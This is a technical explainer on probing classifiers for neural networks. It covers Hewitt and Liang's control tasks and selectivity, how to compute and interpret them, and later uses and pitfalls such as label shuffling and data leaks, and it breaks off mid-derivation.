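# Control tasks, selectivity and related baselines for probing classifiers

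## Why a probe's accuracy is ambiguous

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger neural network to find out what information those activations carry. The method comes mainly from natural language processing, where neural networks replaced older systems that used explicit categories such as noun, verb and subject. The networks use vectors of numbers instead, and nobody can tell by inspection whether anything in those vectors corresponds to a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, traces it to two studies from 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Within about two years, other groups had applied the method to translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers.

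Researchers take a trained network, the probed model, and freeze its weights. They run text through it and record the activation vector, or representation, at a chosen position and layer (one of the successive stages of the network's computation). They pair each representation with a label, usually from human annotators, and train the probe to predict the label from the vector alone. They then report the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to train it. In Belinkov's notation, the probed model is $f$, its representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The accuracy depends on the probe, the probed model, and the datasets used for each, although researchers often quote it as if it described only the model.

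Part-of-speech tagging, for example, assigns each word in a sentence its grammatical category. "Love" is a verb in "they love the city" and a noun in "love is patient". These sentences contain two tokens (occurrences) of one word type (the vocabulary entry "love"). A tagger has to label each token, and the word type does not always determine the label.

Much of the early work used ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers that predicts each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. ELMo yields three vectors per token: one computed from the word's spelling, and one from each recurrent layer. The spelling vector is identical for both tokens of "love", so no probe could use it to tell the noun from the verb. The recurrent layers also draw on the rest of the sentence,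 so their vectors for the two tokens differ. Many later studies used BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained on unlabeled text so that every layer uses the context on both sides of a word. The labels usually come from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of more than 4.5 million words of American English with part-of-speech tags. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports an estimated error rate of 3% for the corpus.

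The founding study of the baselines that this reference explains put these pieces together. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the Treebank's 45 tags from ELMo's first recurrent layer. Their linear probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, each row of $A$ holds the weights for one tag, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. It reached 97.2% accuracy. Their multilayer probe, also known as a multilayer perceptron, first sends $h$ through a hidden layer,

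$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. It reached 97.3%. Given the error rate in the labels, a tenth of a point carries little weight.

The two probes differ far more in size than in accuracy. An ELMo layer gives 1,024 numbers per token, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while a multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. A larger probe has more capacity, meaning it can fit more labelings of the same inputs. A probe with too little capacity can miss information that is present. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise against concluding from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property, in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A probe with too much capacity can reach high accuracy even when the network does not encode the property.

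### How high accuracy can come from the probe

Suppose the network's representation is lossless, meaning that no two sentences share the same representation. Then some function $r$ recovers each sentence $x$ from its representation $h$, so $r(h) = x$. If a task's correct answer $t(x)$ depends only on the sentence, then $t(r(h))$ gives that answer from the representation for every sentence, regardless of what the network learned. As Hewitt and Liang put it, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of a lossless encoding. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, his blog post about the paper, Hewitt compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

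The argument assumes unlimited probe capacity and data. Real probes have limited amounts of both (Hewitt and Liang's had 39,832 training sentences), and training may not find a correct function even if one exists. Some probing results can therefore still be informative, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish a network that has computed parts of speech from one that has only passed the words along. The argument also doesn't require the representation to be lossless, only to keep the information the probe needs for the task. Some researchers restate the argument in terms of mutual information and conclude, surprisingly, that the largest probe is the best one.

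Early proponents of probing knew that a layer can contain information without having it in a usable form. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no layer of a network can contain more information about the right answer than the layer before it. Deeper layers can still improve the form of the information. To illustrate the difference, the paper prints a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image data. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some of that fall may be due to the size of the probe's input, because pooling each channel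 over the whole image gave the probe 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell steadily across blocks with equal numbers of channels, which fits their reading that depth makes the classes easier to separate.

We hardly need the lossless argument to explain a probe's high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, because giving each word its most common tag already works well. For example, "flour" can be a verb but is far more likely to be a noun. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) describes a tagger from 1993 that uses this method, ignoring context, and gets 90% of words right.

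A probe can reproduce this tagger. A token's word type can usually be recovered from its representation. During training the probe receives many tokens of "flour", nearly all labeled as nouns, and learns to pair the word with the label. Most tokens in the held-out text belong to types that also occurred in training, so the learned pairings apply there too. The probe then scores around 90% even if nothing in the representation groups nouns together, and some information from the context has to account for the gap between 90% and 97%. An accuracy of 97.2% therefore doesn't show whether Hewitt and Liang's linear probe worked this way or found a genuine noun-verb distinction in ELMo, and the probe may have done some of both.

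*Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the mixed case with a toy language whose words fall into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network's representations distinguish only two classes, M and N. If the probe received only M or N, its errors would show that the network doesn't distinguish R from S. But real representations also carry word identity, so the probe can memorize which words are R and which are S, and the network then seems to make a distinction that only the probe makes. The post calls this the probe confounder problem, in which the probe combines separate signals, some unrelated to the property, and uses its labels to memorize the rest.

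Some evidence suggests that real probes combine features in this way. When Hewitt and Liang inspected errors by hand, they found that the multilayer probe often tagged the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the Treebank has a singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesized that the multilayer probe detected the final "-s" and the word's status as part of a name independently, then combined them into a category, but they did not test this directly.

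Accuracy is still ambiguous when the same probe is used to compare two layers. Earlier studies found slightly higher tagging accuracy on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second. This could mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. However, word identity may also be easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input words, and the probe could then score higher by memorizing which tag usually goes with each word.

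These results led Hewitt and Liang to reject Alain and Bengio's well-known metaphor of probes as "thermometers" that take readings at many places in a network at once. The comparison holds in one respect, since training a probe never alters the probed model. But a thermometer contributes nothing to the temperature. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as "craftspeople", whose results depend on both their materials and their own abilities. Alain and Bengio had already warned that very large models can fit random labels, and that a probe that overfitted in this way would give meaningless measurements. Their remedy was to reduce the number of features, but they had no measure of how much the probe was contributing.

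### Four claims behind one number

Researchers have also disagreed, often without noticing, about what a high score is evidence for. Belinkov lists terms that early papers used for this, including "quality", "readability" and "extractability", and observes that they were often not precisely defined. The terms cover at least four different claims, and each claim needs its own comparison.

| Claim | For parts of speech in ELMo | What tests it |
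|---|---|---|
| The property can be decoded | A probe can predict tags from the vectors | Held-out accuracy against always guessing the commonest label, with a control task to expose memorization |
| The property is easy to extract | A simple probe or a few examples suffice | Description length, which charges for the probe as well as its errors |
| Training put the property there | ELMo's training on text produced the tag information | The same probe on an untrained network or a simpler representation |
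| The model uses the property | ELMo's word predictions depend on the tag information | An intervention on the activations |

High held-out accuracy is enough to show that a word's tag can be decoded from its vector, even if the probe only recovers the word "flour" and looks up its usual tag. Most people who report a probing result mean to make the stronger claim that the representation itself distinguishes nouns from verbs. Control tasks help test this claim by replacing the real tags with random ones, fixed for each word type, which a probe can recover only by memorizing them.

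*Designing and Interpreting Probes* distinguishes the broad hypothesis behind most probing work, which can't be tested directly, from a narrower one that can. The broad hypothesis is that a network developed a notion of some property unaided and encodes it because it helps with the network's own task. The testable one is that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a specific family of functions, after specific training on a specific dataset, can use them to predict the property on held-out examples better than it could from a baseline representation. The answer may change with a different family of functions or a different baseline.

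Alain and Bengio's lion example illustrates ease of extraction, which can vary widely between representations that hold the same information. The third claim needs separate evidence because a network can make a property easier to read before it has learned anything. In a small digit classifier with random weights, Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

### Decodable and used

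The gap between the first claim and the fourth has caused the most trouble, since many people use probes to learn how a network does its job. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network might encode a property that its training gave it no reason to use. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered a standard dataset to keep only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the three answers. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the unfiltered data, then probed all of them for tense, using sentences of both tenses.

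The filtering made almost no difference. For one recurrent encoder, the probe reached 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sets had no relevant words in common, so memorizing word types cannot explain the result. Part of the explanation is that the researchers had initialized the encoders with word vectors already trained on other text. When they used random vectors instead, accuracy dropped to about 63%, though the filtering again made little difference.

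The filter's rules for identifying tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably survived in the training data. The same paper reports a cleaner test on artificial strings. The network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode some properties incidentally and that probing accuracy should not be used to pinpoint what a model relies on. Their encoders were small by current standards and none was a Transformer, but a counterexample in small networks is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can decode.

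A probe can be useful even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. A monitor that flags dangerous behavior from a model's activations only needs to detect a signal reliably, so Barez and colleagues count detection among the sound uses of probes. Explaining the behavior, however, requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

One way is to erase what the probe found. If a linear probe for a two-valued property reads it along a direction $w$, the experimenter replaces each representation $h$ with

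$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which removes the component along $w$ and leaves that probe with nothing to read. Other directions may carry the same property, so the experimenter trains a new probe on the altered vectors, erases again, and repeats. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to a language model in 2021 and found, as Belinkov recounts, that high probing accuracy did not necessarily go with a large loss in word prediction when the property was gone. An earlier experiment by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had come out the other way. They nudged a language model's activations in the direction that improved a probe for subject-verb agreement, and the model itself got better at test sentences about agreement. The two results are compatible: probes sometimes find features that the model uses, and accuracy does not indicate when.

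Interventions can also be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that erasure may leave traces of the property or damage neighboring information, so a drop in performance need not come from removing the property. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route. Activation patching, a complementary method, copies the component that the probe identified from one input's activations into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. This tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the behavior, whereas erasure tests whether the behavior depends on it. The experimenter must still choose the layer and token position at which to intervene.

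## Building a control task and computing selectivity

Hewitt and Liang use a control task to measure how far a probe can get by memorizing words. The recipe has five steps:

1. Take the label set of the real task, in this case the Penn Treebank's 45 tags.
2. For each word type in the corpus, including types that occur only in the held-out text, draw one tag at random. Each tag's probability is its share of the tokens in the real annotation, so common tags come up often.
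3. Relabel the whole corpus so that every token carries the tag drawn for its type.
4. Train one probe on the real labels and a second probe of the same design on the control labels, using the same representations.
5. Measure the accuracy of both probes on held-out text and subtract.

If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the control labels for a sentence with words $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are

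$$f_{\text{control}}(x_{1:T}) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)),$$

and the result of the subtraction is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose that "love" is randomly assigned the numeral tag. Every token of "love" is then labeled a numeral, whether it is a verb, as in "they love the city", or a noun, as in "love is patient". Grammar and context don't help predict this label, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the label paired with it in training.

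The labels need to be random across types and fixed within each type. As *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains, randomness ensures that no network can have learned the task before the probe is trained. If the control label were a word's first letter, for example, ELMo might already encode it, since it builds its first vector from the word's spelling, and the accuracy would again be ambiguous. Fixing each type's label gives the probe something to learn. If every token received a fresh random label, the training labels would carry no information about the held-out ones, and probes of any size would score at chance.

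In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can fit training data with labels drawn at random for each example. That experiment measures capacity in general, but Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure a probe's capacity for one shortcut, looking up a word's usual tag, which also works on held-out text.

They write that the exact distribution of the random labels isn't crucial, but there is a practical reason to match the real tag distribution. A useless probe that always guesses the most common tag will then score about the same on both tasks, so its selectivity will be close to zero. If the experimenter drew all 45 tags with equal probability, the same probe would do much worse on the control task and would appear selective.

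### What the subtraction means

Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorize from a set of vectors when it has to. Subtracting it from real accuracy does not separate the part that comes from the representation from the part that comes from memorizing. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0, but this does not mean that it got 71.2 points of its real accuracy by memorizing. The two probes are trained separately, and only the one trained on real labels can use the regularities that nouns share.

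Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe memorized, but it doesn't prove it. High selectivity is more informative. A probe that does well on real tags but poorly on the control task, where it has to learn words one at a time, has probably found something that many words with the same tag have in common. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity modestly, as context for a probe's accuracy and a guide to choosing a probe. Other researchers object to penalizing memorization at all.

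### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a probe with perfect memory will miss some control labels, because the held-out text contains words that never occurred in training. Their labels are independent of everything the probe has seen, so it can do no better on them than guess the commonest label. If a share $s$ of held-out tokens belong to types seen in training, and the commonest label has probability $m$, the highest accuracy that a probe can expect is

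$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1 - s)\,m.$$

For example, if 96% of test tokens have types that occurred in training and the most common label covers 14%, the ceiling is $0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.14 = 0.9656$, or 96.6%.

With this ceiling, a probe that scores 97.3% on real tags has a selectivity of 0.7 if it memorizes perfectly. If it couldn't memorize words at all, it would score 14% on the control task, for a selectivity of about 83. The linear probe's 26.0 is fairly low on that scale, and Hewitt and Liang remark that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorization.

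The ceiling, and therefore selectivity, depends on the dataset and how the experimenter splits it. If the training and test sets share no word types, then $s = 0$, every probe scores around $m$ on the control task, and selectivity only compares accuracy on the real task with guessing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in words, uses such a split and therefore calls control tasks inapplicable.

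A split without shared types rules out looking up words, but a probe with enough capacity could still, for example, learn to count letters from spelling information in the vectors, even if the network never counts anything. The character-counting study limits this risk by using a single linear layer without a bias term. For part-of-speech tagging, a split without shared types would also change the real task. English has only a few articles, and if "the" occurs in the training text, no token of "the" can appear in the test.

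### Linear and multilayer probes on part-of-speech tagging

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with multilayer probes that had one or two hidden layers, all trained on ELMo's first recurrent layer. Hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The results are from 2019 and cover only one network, which is now old, but they are still the main reason to prefer linear probes for their selectivity. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity. Because of rounding, some selectivities are off by 0.1 from the difference between the two accuracies shown.

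| Probe | Default settings | Dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |

All nine real accuracies lie within half a point of each other, but the control accuracies range from 64.0% to 94.1%, so real accuracy alone doesn't show how much the probes differ. With default settings, the probe with one hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its slightly higher real accuracy may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything more it found in ELMo.

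However, not all of the multilayer probes' extra capacity goes into memorizing. A comparison of the errors of ten linear and ten multilayer probes showed that the multilayer probes improved most at telling nouns from adjectives inside phrases. For instance, the Treebank tags "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective. The linear probes tended to label such words as nouns, while the multilayer probes more often labeled them correctly. A hidden layer may help to draw this subtle distinction.

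To obtain the settings in the last column, Hewitt and Liang squeezed the representation through a bottleneck of 10 numbers. In a multilayer probe, this means 10 hidden units. In a linear probe, it means replacing the weight matrix $A$ with a product $LR$, where $R$ reduces the 1,024 numbers of the representation to 10 and $L$ turns those into 45 scores. Such a matrix has rank 10. Ignoring biases, the numbers of weights are as follows:

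| Probe | Calculation | Weights | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 1,024 × 45 | 46,080 | 71.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 1,024 × 10 + 10 × 45 | 10,690 | 64.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1,024 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 45 | 1,069,000 | 92.8 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1,024 × 10 + 10 × 45 | 10,690 | 80.6 |

With 99% fewer weights, the multilayer probe's accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of its original weights were unnecessary for tagging. Hewitt and Liang conclude that all their probes, including the linear one, had more capacity than they needed at the default settings.

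The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorize. The 10-unit probe has less than a quarter as many weights as the full linear probe but does better on random labels. It has exactly as many weights as the rank-10 linear probe and differs only in replacing negative numbers with zero, yet their control accuracies are 16.6 points apart. A linear probe must separate any two tags with a flat boundary, while the extra step lets the boundary bend, which makes it easier to group words that share only a random label.

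The paper gives two sizes for the smaller multilayer probe. The caption of its results table and the blog post both give 10 units, but one sentence in the text gives 45. The comparison has the same result with either size. A 45-unit probe would have 48,105 weights, about as many as the full linear probe, and 80.6% is still well above 71.2%.

Hewitt and Liang picked these settings by hand and reported accuracy on the Treebank's development set, the portion set aside for choosing settings, so the selectivities in the last column may be slightly too high. This can't explain a rise as large as the one from 4.5 to 16.6.

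### A control task for dependency edges

Some tasks, such as Hewitt and Liang's second task, dependency edge prediction, have no fixed list of labels. In a dependency tree, every word except the root points to another word in the sentence, its head. In "they love the city", both "they" and "city" point to "love", and "the" points to "city". The task is to find the position of each word's head, which can be any number from 1 to the length of the sentence. An experimenter can't give "city" a fixed random answer such as position 9, because many sentences have fewer than nine words.

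Their solution is to assign each word type a random behavior that makes sense at any length. They draw one of three behaviors with equal probability:

- The word attaches to itself.
- The word attaches to the first word of the sentence.
- The word attaches to the last word of the sentence.

If "city" is randomly assigned the third behavior, every token of "city" points to the end of its sentence. The resulting arrows usually don't form a tree, but they don't need to, because the real task also scores each arrow separately and doesn't require a tree.

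Chance accuracy is higher here than for tags. A guess is right about a third of the time on unseen types, so if 96% of tokens have types seen in training, the ceiling is roughly $0.96 + 0.04 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 97.3%. The control task is also less like the real task than in tagging. About a third of word types attach to themselves in the control task, but no word is its own head in a real tree. Predicting a control head requires only the word's assigned behavior, one of three, and where the sentence begins and ends, whereas finding a real head requires comparing the word with all the others.

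The probes for this task take two representations at a time. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear one, scores each candidate head $h_j$ for the word $h_i$ as $h_j^\top A h_i$ and applies a softmax over all words in the sentence. The multilayer probes score each pair by concatenating the two vectors and passing them through one or two hidden layers. The cells again give real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity.

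| Probe | Default settings | Dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the version with dropout. Subtracting control-task accuracy from linguistic-task accuracy gives 6.6, and a separate table comparing ELMo's layers lists 6.7 for the same probe at default settings, so 6.6 is almost certainly right. The correction matters to the argument because it reduces the default bilinear probe's advantage over the multilayer probes from 15 points or more to about 5 to 7.

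The default probe with one hidden layer has negative selectivity because it learned the arbitrary behaviors slightly better than the real syntax. This does not show that ELMo lacks syntax, since selectivity can fall below zero whenever the control task is easier than the real one. For a probe that can memorize well, learning which of three behaviors each word has is probably easier than learning English grammar.

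Multilayer probes gain several points on the real task here, whereas they gained almost nothing in tagging. The probe with two hidden layers is 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe at default settings, and 1.8 points more accurate after both are adjusted for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear function, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a multilayer probe to extract it. The evidence for this is weaker after adjustment, because the probe with one hidden layer then falls below the bilinear probe in both accuracy and selectivity. Only the probe with two hidden layers remains more accurate, and its selectivity is only 3.0.

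### Which kinds of regularization help

Regularization techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers usually adjust them to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy. This does not discourage memorizing words, because memorization also raises held-out accuracy. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested whether five common methods raised selectivity without greatly reducing accuracy on the real task.

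**Smaller rank or hidden layer.** They tried sizes of 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging, and 5, 10, 50 and 100 for dependency edges. Reducing the size raised selectivity on both tasks with little loss of accuracy. Ten hidden units were enough for tagging and 50 for dependency edges, while probes with hundreds of units were common at the time.

**Weight decay** penalizes large weights during training. At the right strength, it produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges, where it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered accuracy on the real task from 92.3% to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang tried strengths from 0.01 to 10 and could not have known from the setup which to use.

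**Less training data.** They cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of separate words. This raised selectivity for tagging, but it significantly reduced accuracy on the real dependency edge task. Some of the tagging gain must come from a lower ceiling on control task accuracy, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types and so more of the held-out words are new. If only 75% of test tokens had types seen in training, the ceiling would fall from 96.6% to 78.5%, and selectivity would rise even if the probe memorized every word it saw.

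Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers entering a layer to zero during training, so that the probe can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It was the most popular way to regularize probes, but it did not reliably improve the selectivity of multilayer probes. On tagging, dropout of 0.4 lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes. On dependency edges, it raised the selectivity of one by 1.4 points and lowered that of the other by 0.6. Increasing dropout to 0.6 helped the probe with two hidden layers on dependency edges, but not the probe with one.

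**Early stopping.** By default, training could run for up to 100,000 steps, about 40 passes through the data. Stopping after as few as 1,500 steps had little effect on selectivity for tagging but improved the multilayer probes on dependency edges.

Dropout of 0.4 gave the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, while the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose gave 7.9 and only 0.6 points more accuracy on the real task. This contradicts their statement that their chosen settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases. Dropout also helped the linear probe on tagging. The finding that dropout fails therefore applies to multilayer probes, and a researcher using a bilinear probe has good reason to try it.

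No method worked across a broad range of settings. This is a practical reason to use linear or bilinear probes, which were usually more selective without a search over settings. Researchers who use a multilayer probe have to train it on the control task at each setting they consider, because accuracy on the real task barely changes as selectivity rises or falls.

### The recipe in current use

The procedure has changed little since 2019. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) applied it to MasakhaPOS, a dataset of part-of-speech tags for African languages. Aduah and Meyer probed every layer of seven language models in six languages. As in the original procedure, they drew a tag for each unique word from the real tag distribution, relabeled the training, validation and test sets with these tags, and subtracted the accuracy on the control task from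 the accuracy on the real task. They used a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units, as a compromise between keeping the probe simple and capturing properties that a linear probe might miss.

Modern language models often split a word into several subwords, each with its own vector. A control task assigns labels to whole words, so the experimenter has to choose a vector to represent each word. Aduah and Meyer used the first subword's vector and note that other choices could give different results. With the first subword, the control task may be harder when two words begin the same way, because the probe has to tell them apart to memorize their separate labels.

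Selectivity was positive in every layer and language except for some layers in Igbo. At each model's best layer, it ranged from −0.82 for AfriBERTa in Igbo to 43.13 for Nguni-XLMR-large in isiXhosa. The most useful comparison is between XLM-R-large, a model trained on 100 languages, and AfroXLMR-large, which other researchers made by training XLM-R further on 17 African languages. The further training went with higher selectivity in all six languages:

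| Language | XLM-R-large | AfroXLMR-large |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 19.09 | 21.82 |
| Igbo | 3.29 | 7.62 |
| Hausa | 14.54 | 16.56 |
| Luganda | 19.97 | 26.97 |
| isiXhosa | 38.15 | 42.49 |
| Naija Pidgin | 19.56 | 22.03 |

Aduah and Meyer take this as evidence that the adapted model encodes more about these languages. The comparison is reasonable within a row, because the words, labels and ceiling are the same for both models. Comparing rows is riskier because isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a larger share of the words in a test set is likely to be new. That would lower the ceiling and raise selectivity for every model. All seven models do score highest in isiXhosa, including AfriBERTa, which had no isiXhosa in its training data.

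Even within a language, selectivity can rise because the probe gets better at predicting real tags or because it gets worse at memorizing words. Only the two separate accuracies show which happened. Hewitt and Liang faced this problem when they compared ELMo's layers, and it is a good reason to publish both accuracies along with the difference.

For their other two properties, news topics and named entities, Aduah and Meyer compared their probes with probes on untrained networks instead of using control tasks. News topics belong to whole articles, so there is no word type to assign a random label to. Named entities such as "Cape Town" can span several words, and it wasn't obvious to them how to assign random labels to such spans.

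Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested whether linear probes' advantage in selectivity extends beyond ELMo. They probed 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share). Linear probes were again more selective on average than multilayer probes with 64 hidden units. For lexemes, the multilayer probes had higher accuracy on the real task but lower selectivity, the pattern Hewitt and Liang found in 2019.

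Selectivity was between 40 and 60 points for inflection in most models and languages, but it stayed near zero for lexemes, even in early layers where the linear probe got 80% to 100% right. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the high lexeme accuracy. But selectivity is of little use when the real task is close to identifying the word, as it is here. We should expect a score near zero whatever the network encodes, because a lexeme covers only a handful of word forms and the probe has to learn them almost one by one, just as in the control task. For inflection, the probe can learn a rule, since thousands of words share the past tense, often with the same ending.

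Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) extended the recipe to numerical properties and to units larger than a word in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They used selectivity to follow 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Some of their probes predicted a number, such as the probability of a word given the previous word. For these probes, they replaced accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the number that the probe explains. Because this probability depends on two words, the control task gave each pair of words its own random value. For statistics about three words, it gave each triple its own random value.

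They also average over three random seeds for the real task and three for the control task. A single random assignment of control labels can be misleading because a few very common words make up much of any text, and the control accuracy depends partly on which labels those words get.

The right unit for a control task depends on what the probe could memorize. One of Wang and colleagues' probes takes the vector of the last token before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Their control task assigns the random label to that last token. This makes sense because the token is informative by itself. A baseline using only that token predicted the verb's number correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. The probe on the 410-million-parameter model eventually reached about 93%.

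## Shuffling labels when the task is not about words

Assigning a random label to each word type works as a control because words recur. A probe that memorizes the random label for "city" in the training text can use it again when "city" appears in the held-out text. Many recent studies probe whole prompts or single steps of a model's reasoning, few of which occur more than once, so the experimenter has to attach the random labels to something else.

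Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can predict if a language model will answer an exam question correctly from its representation of the question, recorded before it answers. She has 2,000 training questions and 500 held-out questions, with a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. The model gets 60% of the questions right. Her linear probe correctly predicts whether the model's answer will be right or wrong for 82% of the held-out questions, and she wants a control.

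### Random labels that no probe can predict

The obvious control is to give every question its own random label, retrain the probe and subtract. This is a common mistake, because the result doesn't depend on the probe's capacity. Let $p_c$ be the probability of drawing label $c$. A held-out question's random label $\tilde z$ is independent of its vector and of every training label, so the probability that the probe's guess $\hat z$ matches it is

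$$P(\hat z = \tilde z) = \sum_c P(\hat z = c)\, p_c \le \max_c p_c.$$

On average, no probe of any size can beat always guessing the most common label. If the researcher draws "right" 60% of the time, the control probe's expected accuracy is at most 60%. The difference of 22 points or more shows only that 82% is better than guessing. This is why Hewitt and Liang fixed one label per word type.

Scores from individual runs vary around the limit. On a four-way task with 500 test questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a control score of 28% is compatible with chance at 25% and is not evidence that the probe has low capacity.

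Shuffling labels among examples is still useful as a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the real labels $N$ times, retrains the probe each time, and counts the $n$ runs that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{n+1}{N+1}.$$

Adding one counts the real labeling among the shuffles, so $p$ can never be zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula to compare the damage from deleting a probe's direction with that from deleting 500 random directions, which makes the smallest possible value about 0.002. For shuffled labels, a small $p$ means only that the vectors carry something related to the labels, which might be just the subject of the exam question.

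The same shuffle can expose a bug. If a probe clearly beats chance on held-out random labels, those labels must have leaked into its training, perhaps because the researcher used all 2,500 labels to choose which features to keep.

However, shuffling labels token by token misses a leak that is common in work on reasoning. A chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, yields one vector per token, and neighboring vectors are often similar. Suppose every token in a chain has the same label, such as whether the final answer was right, and the researcher splits the tokens randomly between training and test sets. The probe can then recognize a chain it saw in training and repeat its label. Token-by-token shuffling doesn't detect this, because it gives neighboring tokens unrelated labels and the control's accuracy falls to chance. If all the tokens in a chain instead receive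 the same random label, the control can score above chance by recognizing chains, which reveals the leak.

The leak is easy to prevent by splitting the data by sequence. Jiang divides sequences 80/20 between training and test before breaking them into positions, so no sequence contributes positions to both. Whole chains are also the right unit to shuffle in the permutation test here. Shuffling 185 tokens from one chain individually treats them as independent observations, which makes the p-value too small.

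### A linear probe can memorize 2,000 prompts

Training accuracy on random labels measures capacity, since the probe is trained on those labels and can memorize them. But when vectors have as many dimensions as those of current language models, even the simplest probe often reaches 100% training accuracy.

Stack the 2,000 training vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$ with 4,096 columns. If no row is a combination of the others, then for any list $y$ of labels $+1$ and $-1$ the equation

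$$Hw = y$$

has a solution $w$. A linear probe with weights $w$ gets every training label right, whatever the labels are.

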